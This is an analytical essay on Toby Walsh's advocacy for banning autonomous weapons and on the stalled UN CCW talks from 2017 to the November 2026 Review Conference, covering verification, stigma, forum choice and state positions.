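After the technology panel, Sweden asked whether anyone could verify a ban on autonomous weapons. Russell and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher at New York University, replied that states could do so in cooperation with industry, much as they verify the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that treaty, governments declare the plants that handle certain chemicals, and international inspectors visit them. They cautioned that misuse would be harder to verify or attribute once the weapons were in service, for example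 because someone could override the software and change the mission.

That reservation is serious because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can have the same body, motor and explosive, and differ only in a program that the owner could remove before an inspection and reinstall afterwards. A chemical plant is much harder to disguise. But Walsh's argument is about mass killing, which requires manufacturing thousands of machines. Inspectors who could not find an illegal program might still notice a factory making tens of thousands of armed micro-drones. Verification like that used for chemical weapons therefore looks most plausible for the weapons that Walsh and Russell feared most, and much less plausible for a few converted drones or for larger systems that armies already fly by remote control.

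Cuba had asked whether a ban would hold back civilian AI. The panellists were more united on this question, and thought it would not. Russell compared such a ban to Britain's ban on automatic weapons, which does not stop anyone from using metal for other things.

Even some supporters worried about enforcement. Mary-Anne Williams of the University of Technology Sydney, who had signed the 2015 letter, told Scimex that enforcing a ban would be "highly problematic". She feared that it would leave countries such as Australia defenceless against others that ignored it, and pointed out that people could already drop a bomb from a shop-bought drone.

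In his 2015 article on why the weapons should be banned, Walsh answered the objection that weapon bans do not work by appealing to stigma more than to inspectors. He conceded that nobody can uninvent the technology. But he wrote that no arms company will sell a blinding laser because it carries enough stigma, and he hoped the same would become true of autonomous weapons. He thought even a partly effective ban would probably be worth having.

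This is a sensible standard, since critics rarely demand that other laws work perfectly. The chemical weapons treaty did not prevent the sarin attack that killed dozens in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, in April 2017, but few people think the world would be better off without it. However, stigma works best on companies that sell openly and care about their reputation, and does less to restrain a government that builds weapons in its own laboratories and believes its rivals are doing the same. Armies also had little need for blinding lasers, whereas several were already spending heavily on autonomy.

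### "Too early"

The United States and Britain told the meeting that it was "too early" to support a prohibition. Israel spoke of the "futuristic nature" of the weapons and wanted a careful, incremental approach. Russia said on the Monday that deployment of the weapons was too far away. The technology panellists disagreed, saying that crude autonomous weapons were ready now, although ones that could comply with the law were far away.

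Part of this dispute goes back to the definitions of 2016. Britain had told the General Assembly's First Committee in October that LAWS "do not and may never exist". That is plausible if the term means a machine that understands its commander's intentions, but the drones in Russell's film understand nothing. Marcus warned that AI that does not really understand the world may be scarier than AI that does, and Walsh wrote in an article that month that he was most worried about "stupid AI". A ban can therefore be nearly too late for the weapon Walsh described even if it is too early for the one Britain had in mind.

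Chile replied to the states that were waiting that if the weapons do not exist, nobody should mind prohibiting them. This argument would only persuade a government that has no plans to build them. In October, Russia had openly rejected any "preventive limitations or prohibitions" on prospective weapons of this type and the technologies behind them.

France and Germany proposed, as a compromise, a political declaration followed by a code of conduct, neither legally binding. Belgium, Spain, Switzerland and the European Union supported it. Pakistan would accept a declaration only as a step towards a treaty, and the Non-Aligned Movement, which has more than 100 member states, wanted new international law. The United States opposed both a political and a legal agreement at that stage, and under the consensus rule its opposition was enough to block either. At about seven on the Friday evening,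 the group adopted a report recommending ten more days of talks in 2018, half the four weeks the Campaign had asked for.

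## Walsh's verdict on the stalled talks, from 2017 to 2026

At the side event in November 2017, Walsh said, "I am actually quite confident that we will ban these weapons," according to AFP's *Calls mount for action on 'killer robots' after UN talks*. His only doubt was whether states would find the courage soon enough, or would "wait for people to die first". The Independent printed the same words the following Monday in *‘Killer robots’ will start slaughtering people if they’re not banned soon* (Sulleyman, 2017), which credits the quotation to AFP.

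Walsh gave no date for the ban, so his forecast cannot strictly be proven wrong. His worry that autonomous weapons will kill people before states agree on a ban is easier to check.

### The boycott of KAIST

Five months later Walsh put pressure on a university instead of governments. KAIST, a leading South Korean science and technology university, had opened a centre for military AI with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems. In early April 2018 more than 50 AI researchers signed a letter that Walsh had organised. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research projects until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control.

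The letter made headlines the week before the GGE met again in Geneva. At the meeting, Human Rights Watch mentioned the letter, without naming Walsh, and a protest by thousands of Google employees against an AI project for the American military. The group told delegates that KAIST had "immediately clarified" that it would not work towards such weapons and rejected them on ethical and other grounds. Walsh then called off the boycott.

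The boycott worked quickly because universities need foreign collaborators and KAIST gave up little by providing the assurance. It denied that it had ever intended to build such weapons, and it kept the centre. The South Korean government, which did not depend on Walsh's colleagues in the same way, continued to oppose a treaty.

### Whom he blamed, 2018 to 2019

At the April meeting Human Rights Watch asked states to agree in November to negotiate a new protocol and to finish it by the end of 2019, but the states did neither. The annual meeting of November 2018 ended at 11:55 on the Friday night with a decision to keep talking, with no clear objective and less time than before, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Handful of Countries* (2018). The following March the Campaign told the GGE that its faith in the forum was "rapidly dissipating". It suspected military powers of using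 the talks to placate civil society.

Walsh did not attack the forum in this way. In his book *2062* (2018), he counted 23 countries in favour of a ban, mostly those most likely to have the weapons used against them, and admitted that this was "some distance" from a majority of the UN, let alone a consensus. The passage appears in an excerpt, *The one job that will disappear by 2062*, where he also repeated his 2017 worry that the world would have to witness the weapons' effects before outlawing them.

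In the book, he warned that the world would be much worse if the weapons were commonplace "in twenty years' time" with no laws to govern them. In his essay for IDEES, written in about 2019, he shortened this to a decade, because manufacturers were ready to take the technology out of the laboratory. In both, he was warning about what would happen without a treaty, not predicting when states would agree on one.

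In a 2019 New York Times interview, reprinted in The Sunday Guardian as *Toby Walsh, AI expert, is racing to stop the killer robots*, Walsh named the opponents of a ban as the United States, Britain, Russia, Israel and South Korea. He said China wanted to ban the deployment of the weapons but not their development, and that companies would make "a huge amount of money" selling the weapons and the defences against them. In 2017 he had spoken of states' courage, which suggests that they knew what was right but hesitated. By 2019 he was also describing states and companies with something to lose from a ban.

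### Did Walsh return to Geneva?

Walsh has no documented appearance at a GGE session or side event after November 2017. Intagliata reported in *Should Robots Have a License to Kill?* that Walsh spoke about killer robots at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in February 2019. Mary Wareham also spoke at the meeting, which had no connection to the UN.

In 2022 Walsh told the Ukrainian journalist Yuliia Danylenko that he had spoken to the UN "about half a dozen times", at the invitation of Human Rights Watch and the Campaign, and at the CCW in particular (*There's one thing Orwell got wrong*). Three of these appearances are documented, one in New York in 2015 and two in Geneva, in 2016 and 2017. The others could be later side events, or private meetings such as the briefing he gave a UN under-secretary-general, which he mentioned in the 2019 interview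 without giving a date.

### Libya and the failure of 2021

While the GGE was meeting in August 2021, Walsh (2021), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and World War III*, asked the diplomats to negotiate "a treaty limiting their use". He began with a UN report that government forces in Libya had hunted down rebels the year before with Turkish-made drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. By this account, armies had started using the weapons before any ban, as he had feared. He still thought there was time to stop them. It is less clear whether the weapons had killed anyone, and Dawes (2022), in *UN fails to agree on ‘killer robot’ ban*, wrote only that they "may have killed" people for the first time.

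The Sixth Review Conference that December could have given the GGE a mandate to negotiate. According to Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*, it ended without agreement on any rules, notably because Russia and the United States were opposed. Some campaigners told Fortune (2021) that the failure was an opportunity, because the 60 or so countries that wanted a ban could now take the matter to a forum where a handful of states could not block one.

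Walsh's next article appeared in The Conversation in June 2022, after Russia had barred him and 119 other Australians from entering the country. He suspected he was barred for criticising the POM-3, a Russian landmine with a sensor that detects footsteps. Russia said the mine used AI to recognise Russian soldiers, and Walsh called the claim absurd because Russian and Ukrainian footsteps shake the ground in the same way. He wrote that the UN talks were "moving slowly" but that it was not too late. He also criticised the Australian government, which he said had "taken a back seat".

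### A smaller ban

In the interview with Danylenko, Walsh also asked for less than before. He reasoned that any limit had to be one UN delegates would realistically accept, and he thought they might agree to ban AI that identifies, tracks and destroys human targets. A machine could still be allowed to recognise a tank's profile, if it could tell a tank from an ambulance.

This rule is easier to apply than his earlier ban on "offensive" weapons because nobody has to decide whether a border gun is defensive. It permits the Phalanx, which shoots at missiles, and forbids the Korean sentry robot, which shoots at people. It would also forbid the small drones in his argument about mass killing. People could still die, since a tank has a crew, but the weapon would be targeting the tank rather than the people inside. The Red Cross had recommended a similar prohibition in 2021, so Walsh was moving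 towards a position with serious support.

In August 2023, Walsh still thought the CCW should cover autonomous weapons, according to *AI weaponry should be banned from the battlefield* (Martin, 2023), a UNSW article about a podcast. He said he was "quite hopeful" that states would ban them "at some point", but worried again that states usually regulate a weapon only after seeing its horrors.

"Quite hopeful" is weaker than "quite confident", but these were spoken remarks, so the difference may mean little. Walsh's worry changed less over these six years than his demand did. He has no known later verdict on the Geneva talks. His 2022 book, *Machines Behaving Badly*, does not give one either. The message he drew from it for Danylenko was the general one that technology is not destiny.

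### Two tracks, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the UN General Assembly in New York also took up autonomous weapons. It decides by vote, so no state has a veto there. It adopted its first resolution on the subject that December with 152 votes in favour, and another a year later with 166. The second led to two days of informal consultations in May 2025. Acheson (2025), in *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 2, No. 2*, judged that these had widened the discussion and brought in delegations that had no seat in Geneva. But neither resolution opened treaty negotiations, and the large majorities had voted for more discussion, which is much easier to support than a ban.

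In 2023, the CCW's members gave the GGE a three-year mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the work in a 2025 briefing, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. After each session, he revised a "rolling text" that set out what a future instrument might prohibit and what it might only regulate. Australia, which had evidently become more active in the talks, was one of the four countries helping him consult the others.

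The GGE finished in September 2026 with a report that was heavily watered down, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Ministers and UN officials meeting in New York that month still asked states to start negotiating at the CCW's Review Conference in November (Future of Life Institute, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin*, 2026).

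### "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument"

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 with a video message from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who urged states to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Russia blocked the agenda the same day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so delegates spent the week in informal talks. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

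Most of the room wanted more than that. By the middle of the week 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold, who favours a treaty, followed the text as it shrank:

- Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- On Friday afternoon the draft spoke of a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
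- During the night this became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2:00 on Saturday the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Countries that wanted rules, including Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland, gave way because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. The GGE will report back in 2028.

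A mandate to "elaborate" a text can lead to a treaty. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted one five years later. But that resolution specified a convention, whereas an "instrument" can be anything from a treaty to a political declaration. States have moved from drafting elements of a text, under the 2023 mandate, to drafting the text itself, though any one of them can still prevent it from becoming law.

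Walsh has no known comment on this outcome. According to Stanciuc's account, all five of the opponents he named in 2019 were still resisting binding rules, along with Japan and Turkey. In 2018 he had thought a majority was some distance away, but now 98 of the UN's 193 members, just over half, supported a binding instrument, though not necessarily a complete ban. There was still no consensus, and his forecast of a ban had not come true after nine years.

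Whether people have died first depends on which weapons count as autonomous. Campaigners say armies have already tested or used killer robots in Ukraine and Gaza. Drones have killed many people in recent wars, but a person controls many of those drones. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* describes an intermediate type, in which a human chooses the target and the drone can then follow and strike it even if jamming cuts the radio link. Under the American definition, such a drone isn't autonomous, because a person selected the target. But it is close to the small technical step Walsh had been warning about since 2015.

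### Why the talks stalled

Campaigners usually blame the consensus rule for the stalled talks, as Human Rights Watch (2018) did. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, blamed it for the "empty agreement" of 2026 in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*. On the last night in Geneva, one delegation's objection to a verb outweighed 98 states, which supports their view. But the rule explains only how a minority gets its way, not why it objects, and states banned blinding lasers under the same rule in 1995.

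The interests of military powers and arms companies, which Walsh cited in 2019, explain that difference, because armies expect far more from autonomy than they did from blinding lasers. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command a month before the conference. The Campaign had also told the GGE in 2019 that the states opposing a treaty were the ones investing in the weapons.

This explanation is incomplete too. According to In den Bosch, many states, "if not all", wanted some of the benefits expected from these weapons, so some supporters of a treaty must have wanted them too. And if Walsh is right that cheap autonomous weapons will spread to everyone, the leading powers have an interest in stopping them. Those powers may not believe him, or may expect their rivals to cheat.

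Some of the disagreement is about substance. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found that states still differed over what LAWS are and how to keep them under human control, even after a productive session that September. In den Bosch gave the examples of whether the definition should include existing defensive systems and whether indirect human control of a weapon is enough. He also asked whether taking the device out of its box counts as human intervention, and thought it probably doesn't.

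States also disagree about how fully the existing law of war covers autonomous weapons. Under one draft in November 2026, the new instrument would have served mainly to "clarify" or "codify" that law, with new rules only "where necessary". A government that thinks existing law is sufficient can oppose a treaty in good faith.

States would face these questions in any other forum. But the questions don't explain the final night very well, because delegates were arguing about whether to negotiate at all and whether the result would bind anyone. Governments can start negotiating before they agree on a definition. The interests of the military powers are probably the main reason for the deadlock, and the consensus rule lets those powers block an agreement.

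### The CCW or another forum

In den Bosch argued for staying with the CCW, whose 128 parties include all the major military powers, unlike those of some other weapons treaties. He would rather take longer and have "everybody on board" than reach a quick agreement with little support from militarily important states. The arms-race argument lends his position some support, because the race Walsh fears begins when a major power pushes ahead. A treaty without the United States, Russia and China would not directly restrain the countries most able to start that race.

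The case for leaving the CCW rests on two precedents. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened its rules on landmines but would not ban anti-personnel mines, so Canada led willing states to a separate treaty, which they signed in Ottawa in 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions in the "Oslo Process", after a CCW review conference in 2006 failed to agree on negotiations. Neither treaty needed the consent of the United States, Russia or China, and none of the three has joined either.

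Walsh has used the landmine treaty as evidence that an incomplete ban can be worth having. In the IDEES essay he credited it with destroying 40 million mines, which spared many children. His later example, the POM-3, shows the treaty's limits, because Russia never joined and used the mine in Ukraine. The stigma against landmines can also weaken among members, and five European countries that border Russia, including Finland and Poland, have since left the treaty.

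After the 2026 conference, Tegmark asked frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard", and Løvold concluded that serious states would have to go elsewhere. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, was more cautious. He told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that a new Oslo Process would depend on what the CCW produces in 2027 and 2028 and, if it produces nothing, on whether the majority is willing to move.

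The case for keeping every country in the talks depends on the chance that they will all eventually agree to something. After 13 years that chance looks small, and a majority could start negotiations through the General Assembly without Russia's consent. But some of the 98 might not join. The governments that dropped "prohibitions and restrictions" in a single night to keep Russia and the United States in the process evidently care a lot about having them there.
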